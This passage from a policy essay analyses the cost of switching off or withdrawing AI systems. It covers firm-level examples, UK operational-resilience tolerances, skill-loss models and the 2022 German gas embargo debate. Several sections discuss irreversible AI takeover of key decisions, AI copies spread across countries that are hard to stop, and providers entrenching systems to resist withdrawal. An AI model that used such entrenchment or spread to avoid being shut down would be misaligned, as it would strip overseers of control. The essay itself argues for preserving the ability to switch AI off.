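| Net gain if the AI's expected harm is $10m a year | $1.3m | −$6.8m | −$0.2m |
| Net gain if it is $50m a year | $41.3m | $33.2m | $33.7m |

At the lower level of harm, firm A should stop using the AI and firm B should not. At the higher level, both should stop. Eight weeks' notice halves firm B's cost, but the AI could leak records during those weeks, which offsets part of the saving. If expected harm were above about $53 million a year, firm B would do better to switch the AI off at once.

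The decision depends heavily on whether the chance of a leak is 2% or 10%, and researchers will often not know which it is. A more precise estimate of the outage cost would not help them much to find out.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make this kind of comparison for human extinction. They conclude that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a lot to reduce even a small risk of extinction from an AI able to do all human work. The planner might prefer not to develop such an AI at all if nobody could remove the risk entirely. The result can reverse if people's wellbeing rises without limit as they get richer, because the chance of enormous wealth can then outweigh the risk.

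Growiec and Prettner also expect that people could not reverse such an AI's takeover of the main decisions. If they are right, a government that keeps waiting for withdrawal to get cheaper may lose the choice altogether.

### Limits that a total cost can hide

Some consequences, such as deaths or the loss of essential services, might rule out a withdrawal whatever its total cost. A total in pounds doesn't separate them from other losses, since £1 billion of missed boat trips counts the same as £1 billion of unanswered emergency calls. A government could refuse any withdrawal that left ambulances without a control room. But it would also have to count the deaths that the AI causes. Otherwise, a hospital could keep a diagnostic system that kills more patients than its removal would.

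The timing of losses can also matter more than their total. Suppose firm B has $6 million in cash and cannot borrow. After a sudden withdrawal, it loses $1.26 million in the first week and slightly less each week after that. It runs out of money in week six, although it could answer every enquiry again by week 19. With eight weeks' notice, it loses $3.85 million in total before it recovers, and it survives. Sudden withdrawal is impractical here because the firm's reserves run out before it can recover. A government could fix this with a loan, but a loan would not help a hospital if its medicines ran out before anyone could restart deliveries.

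The remaining case is a function with no fallback at any price. In the earlier formula, $r$, the capacity that new staff add each week, is then zero. This case is probably more common over weeks than over years. No one can train a radiologist in a month, whatever the salary, but a country can train many in a decade. So whether a fallback is possible also depends on how much notice people get.

### Impact tolerance as a working model

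Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to set a limit of this kind, called an "impact tolerance", for each important service, such as making payments. This tolerance is the maximum disruption the firm could tolerate, and it must include a length of time.

The PRA suggests that a firm find the limit by imagining the service is unavailable for some period and asking whether this would endanger the firm, its insurance customers or the stability of the financial system. If not, the firm imagines a longer period. If the danger would begin after five days, the firm has to set its tolerance within five days.

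The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects consumers and markets, has a similar rule. Its *Building operational resilience* sets the tolerance at the first point where a disruption would cause consumers intolerable harm or put market integrity at risk. *Three peaks of consumer protection* (2023), by the law firm Browne Jacobson, reports that the FCA uses "intolerable harm" to mean harm from which consumers cannot easily recover. The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* lists what firms should consider, including how vulnerable their customers are, how much money they could lose and whether several services might fail together.

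The two limits can differ. In one of the PRA's examples, a firm that looks after securities for small investment companies judges that an outage could harm its customers after six hours but would put its own survival at risk only after eight.

A tolerance can also set a minimum level of service. Suppose firm B decides that it can answer fewer than half of its enquiries for at most four weeks. If the AI were withdrawn suddenly, firm B would stay below half for eight weeks and break the limit. Firm A would stay within the limit because its staff can answer 60% from the first day. Firm B would also stay within it if given eight weeks' notice, because its staff could answer exactly half by the time the AI was withdrawn. This test shows whether a withdrawal is practical without putting a monetary value on any enquiry.

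Two other features of the rules would be useful for AI. Firms must assume that a disruption will happen, whatever its cause or probability, so a bank cannot excuse a missing fallback by arguing that its AI supplier is reliable. The bank also remains responsible if the supplier's failure makes it exceed the tolerance.

The rules would need changes to fit a withdrawal, because they are about services that stop and come back, and a withdrawn AI system may never return. Firms only have to stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios, and many would probably not count the loss of every AI model as plausible. But the PRA also asks them to test scenarios in which they expect to exceed their tolerances. It accepts that rapid technological change may temporarily prevent a firm from staying within its tolerance, and a bank that had adopted AI quickly might use this as an excuse.

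A firm may switch off an unsafe system even if the outage would exceed the tolerance. The PRA gives the example of a firm that cannot be sure its data are correct, where continuing the service may do more damage than suspending it. The FCA likewise tells firms not to resume a service if doing so would put clients at greater risk. The tolerance therefore shows how quickly a firm needs a replacement, but it doesn't settle whether the firm should switch the AI off.

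### Will the off switch become unusable?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to make the cost of switching off AI prohibitive. In their account, companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that do, so most adopt it. AI then speeds up business until only more AI can keep up, and people lose the skills to take back the work. Essential infrastructure and markets would come to depend on AI and might collapse without it. The researchers expect the same dependence in the armed forces, because a country that gave up military AI would be weaker than its rivals.

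Competition is a serious obstacle to keeping fallbacks, because they cost money. If firm A pays for reserve staff and firm B doesn't, firm B can charge less until the AI stops. A rule requiring both to keep reserves would remove firm B's advantage, but not the advantage of a foreign competitor without such a rule. The military case is harder still, since no regulator has authority over the countries involved.

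Sienicki and Sienicki, who think that preparation can prevent this, list six things on which people's ability to intervene depends:

- whether they can find the dangerous process
- whether they can observe what it does
- whether they have the authority to stop it
- whether they can isolate it
- how much important work depends on it
- whether an independent fallback exists

The cost of an outage doesn't measure how hard a system is to stop. Losing a system could cost little, but stopping it could still be hard if, for example, copies of it were running in several countries.

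Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that redundancy can make an AI system harder to control. Extra copies may keep a service going when one copy fails, but if the system itself is dangerous, they give an operator more to shut down and aren't a useful fallback if they share its fault.

Neither paper measures how dependence develops. In the cases from earlier sections, most fishing boats had lost their alternative to GPS, while cruise lines still trained their navigators to work without it. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, but with other AI models. Nobody has yet tested whether a large organisation that has relied on AI for years can go back to working without it.

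### A model of a tipping point

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that human skill could collapse abruptly once AI becomes capable enough. Their model has two equations:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\left[\gamma (K-H) + \delta D\right]$$

$H$ is people's skill, $D$ the share of work they hand to AI, and $K$ the AI's skill, each between 0 and 1. People learn at speed $\alpha$ from the work they still do and forget at speed $\beta$ as they hand work over. The small constant $\varepsilon$ lets them relearn a skill they have lost completely. They hand over more work when the AI is better than they are and when others do the same, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are the strengths of these two effects.

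The equations create a loop. A better AI gets more of the work, so people practise less and their skill falls, which makes the AI better by comparison. In simulations, Park and colleagues found that skill drops steeply within a narrow range of $K$:

| AI's skill ($K$) | People's skill in the long run ($H$) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

In this model, the threshold is about 0.85. People who lost their AI at $K = 0.90$ would have little skill left to fall back on.

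The threshold depends heavily on assumptions. In the equations alone, a society that has all its skills and hands over no work stays that way for any $K$ below 1. The figure of 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people, in which random differences push some into dependence earlier. It is the value of $K$ at which skill falls fastest, and it ranges from 0.82 to 0.92 when Park and colleagues vary the other parameters. They measure $K$ by dividing AI scores on four tests by human experts' scores, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. They note that test scores may overstate how well AI does real work.

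Each rate of forgetting comes from a single observation, so each curve was bound to fit that observation. The observations also cover very different periods. The last column below applies the rates to ten years in which people do none of the work themselves.

| Skill | Observed loss | Fitted rate of forgetting | Skill left after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding growths in the bowel | 21% in 12 weeks | 0.02 a week | almost none |
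| Finding one's way without GPS | about 30% in three years | 0.01 a month | 30% |
| Keeping track of a flight | 38% in about 20 years | 0.002 a month | 79% |

At these rates, doctors would forget more than 40 times as fast as pilots. Experienced doctors seem unlikely to lose nearly all their skill in ten years, so a rate measured over 12 weeks probably doesn't hold that long. Whether a fallback would still work after ten years of AI use therefore depends on which skill it needs and which study the analyst trusts.

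Park and colleagues also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022, using internet access as the measure of delegation. The fit is close, but falling scores have many possible causes. Even if the internet were one of them, the data contain no collapse, so they can't confirm a threshold. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis that follows from the model, and say current evidence supports only the rates of forgetting.

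Their claim that dependence is nearly irreversible matters most for withdrawal, and it looks too strong. They expect recovery from almost no skill to take about $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, which is $100/\alpha$ with their value of $\varepsilon$. But a withdrawal sets $D$ to zero, and solving their first equation with $D=0$ gives about $4.6/\alpha$ to get back to half of full skill, less than a twentieth as long. They warn that a society could need centuries to recover. That might follow from the slow rate of learning in their school data, but those data describe changes in national averages, not how fast a trained person can learn a job.

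The slow start to recovery also comes from the model's assumption that people with no skill learn very slowly because they have nothing to build on. Real learners can use teachers, manuals and experts from other countries. Park and colleagues find that recovery is almost three times as fast if $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 instead of 0.01, and suggest keeping $\varepsilon$ high through training programmes and apprenticeships.

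Regular practice also raises long-run skill in the model. With $K$ at 0.90, making people do 20% of tasks without AI raises it from 0.16 to 0.31, and 40% raises it to 0.53. Frequent AI failures have a similar effect because they force people to practise. A very reliable AI could therefore be harder to withdraw than one that fails every few weeks, though users would report far fewer losses from it.

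### The German debate about Russian gas

In 2022, Germany debated whether its economy could withstand giving up Russian gas, and then found out. Russia had supplied 55% of the country's gas before invading Ukraine, and some Germans wanted to stop buying it. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations forecast that stopping would cut output by 6% to 12%.

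Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) published a much lower estimate in *What if?* less than two weeks after the invasion. They expected output to be 0.5% to 3% lower in the first year. They assumed that other suppliers could replace only a little of the gas and that power stations could switch to coal, which left households and industry with 30% less gas. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called relying on such mathematical models irresponsible, and Germany kept buying Russian gas.

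The main disagreement was about how easily companies could replace gas with something else. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. An elasticity of 0 corresponds to the fixed recipes of the previous section, and 1 to the Cobb-Douglas function. If normal output is 1, the simple version of the model is

$$Y = \left[a\, g^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

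Here $Y$ is output, $g$ is the share of the gas that remains, and $a$ is gas's share of total spending, about 1% in Germany. The table applies this formula to gas and to the earlier example of a bank that loses 40% of its call-centre services, which make up 5% of its costs.

| Elasticity ($\sigma$) | Output lost with 20% less gas | Output lost with 30% less gas | Output lost by the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
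| 0 | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11.3% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.5% |

Bachmann and colleagues assumed an elasticity of substitution of 0.1, lower than most measurements, and rounded the resulting loss of 2.3% up to 3% for safety. If they had assumed 0.05 with the same loss of gas, their formula would have given 11%, close to the forecasts of ruin. A small change in this uncertain number can therefore move the forecast from a manageable loss to a disaster.

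Russia reduced gas supplies to Germany from June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) found that German output grew by almost 2% over 2022 as a whole, but fell by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stayed about level. Heavy energy users, such as chemical and glass makers, cut production by nearly 20%, but the damage did not spread to their customers, partly because those customers could import the same materials.

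Moll and Schularick had worked on the original estimate, so they were judging their own forecast. Hassan, an economist at Boston University, agrees in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023) that events confirmed the forecast. He says the cut-off was possibly a major shock for BASF, but not for the whole economy.

The comparison isn't exact because the forecast measured output against a Germany that still had Russian gas, which nobody could observe. A loss of 1% to 3% is possible, but 12% is not, because Germany would have had to grow by about 12% with Russian gas in a period of near stagnation.

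Germany had two advantages that it might not have had in a sudden withdrawal. First, extra imports from countries such as Norway and the United States replaced most of the lost Russian gas, which equalled 41% of Germany's earlier consumption. Consumption fell by 20%, compared with the forecast 30%. Second, Germany kept receiving and storing some Russian gas for five months after March, when supporters of an embargo wanted the imports to stop.

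Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany could have managed without the Russian gas that arrived between April and August 2022. Its gas stores were about 65% full at the end of the following winter, and would have been about 25% full without that gas, assuming that people had used the same amount and other countries had sold as much. Moll and colleagues also argue that an earlier stop would have made companies start adapting sooner. In their summary at Brookings, they call the delay a "major missed opportunity" to help Ukraine.

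The German result supports scepticism about forecasts of ruin, but it doesn't show that every withdrawal is affordable. In the table, the bank loses 18% of its output at the same elasticity at which Germany loses 0.7%, because the bank spends proportionally more on the service than Germany did on gas and loses a larger share of it. If the service disappeared completely, the formula would give an output of zero for any elasticity below 1. Germany never faced a complete loss of gas, since it could still buy from other countries. An order to withdraw all AI of one kind would be closer to losing gas from every country at once.

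Imports could reduce the cost of even that order if it applied in only one country. German companies cut their gas use by importing ammonia made with gas elsewhere. A country that banned a type of AI could likewise import software or designs that such AI had produced, but part of the danger would then move abroad.

### Who pays and who decides

The inequality adds up everyone's losses, but the person who decides may bear only some of them. If a leak at firm B would harm its customers and the firm expects to pay a tenth of the damage, its own expected losses would be $5 million even at the higher level of risk. It would therefore keep the AI rather than pay $16.8 million to withdraw it, although the total expected harm of $50 million makes withdrawal the better choice. A regulator may have the opposite bias, because people would blame it for a leak but it would not pay for unanswered enquiries.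 It might order the withdrawal even when the expected harm was only $10 million, less than the cost of withdrawing.

Governments have often switched off the internet despite the cost, partly because other people bore that cost. In Germany's debate over a Russian gas embargo, the companies that would have lost most argued against it, and the benefit would have gone mostly to Ukrainians, who had no vote in Germany.

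Industry leaders may have been sincere. As Moll and colleagues explain, a plant manager can be right that a furnace cannot run without gas, but wrong to conclude that the economy can't. Customers can buy glass elsewhere, and the furnace may switch to oil given a few months. Likewise, an engineer who reports that a process cannot run without a particular AI model may be right about the process even if the model can still be withdrawn.

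An AI provider could use a high outage cost to argue that the government must not switch off its system. The provider would know more about its customers than the regulator does, and could pay for the study. The easiest way to get a high estimate would be to assume that all AI disappears suddenly and nobody adapts, even if the order gave six months' notice and applied to one company. A regulator should therefore ask for the estimated cost of the withdrawal it is considering, and for the result if $\sigma$ or the speed of hiring were somewhat higher.

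The provider could also raise the actual cost of an outage, for instance by building its AI so deeply into customers' software that they can't change supplier. It would then have a real argument against withdrawal, because removing the system would hurt its customers. If regulators always gave way to that argument, providers would gain by making their systems harder to remove.

### Using the same figure to pay for a fallback

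The outage cost that a provider cites against withdrawal also shows how much a fallback could save. In the previous section, a fallback like firm A's would have saved firm B $9.45 million after a sudden stop, so firm B's high outage cost is a reason for it to keep more staff. The PRA wants firms to use impact tolerances in this way. It says boards should base their investments on them, and a firm that finds it can't stay within a tolerance must plan how to fix the problem.

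A fallback also makes the decision to withdraw a system less dependent on cost. In the first table, firm A could act on a 2% risk of a leak, while firm B had to wait for stronger evidence. With better fallbacks, regulators could act on earlier and weaker warnings.

Firms may not build fallbacks if they expect the government to protect them from a withdrawal. Bachmann and colleagues faced the same problem with gas, and advised the government to commit to high gas prices for a long time, so that people would start saving early, and to support poorer households in ways that didn't weaken the reason to save. Hassan also considers this kind of policy essential to the German outcome, because the forecast assumed that prices would still give people a reason to adapt. For AI, a government could give affected firms a fixed sum, regardless of how long they kept the old system. Repeated exemptions would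 instead reward the firms that had prepared least.
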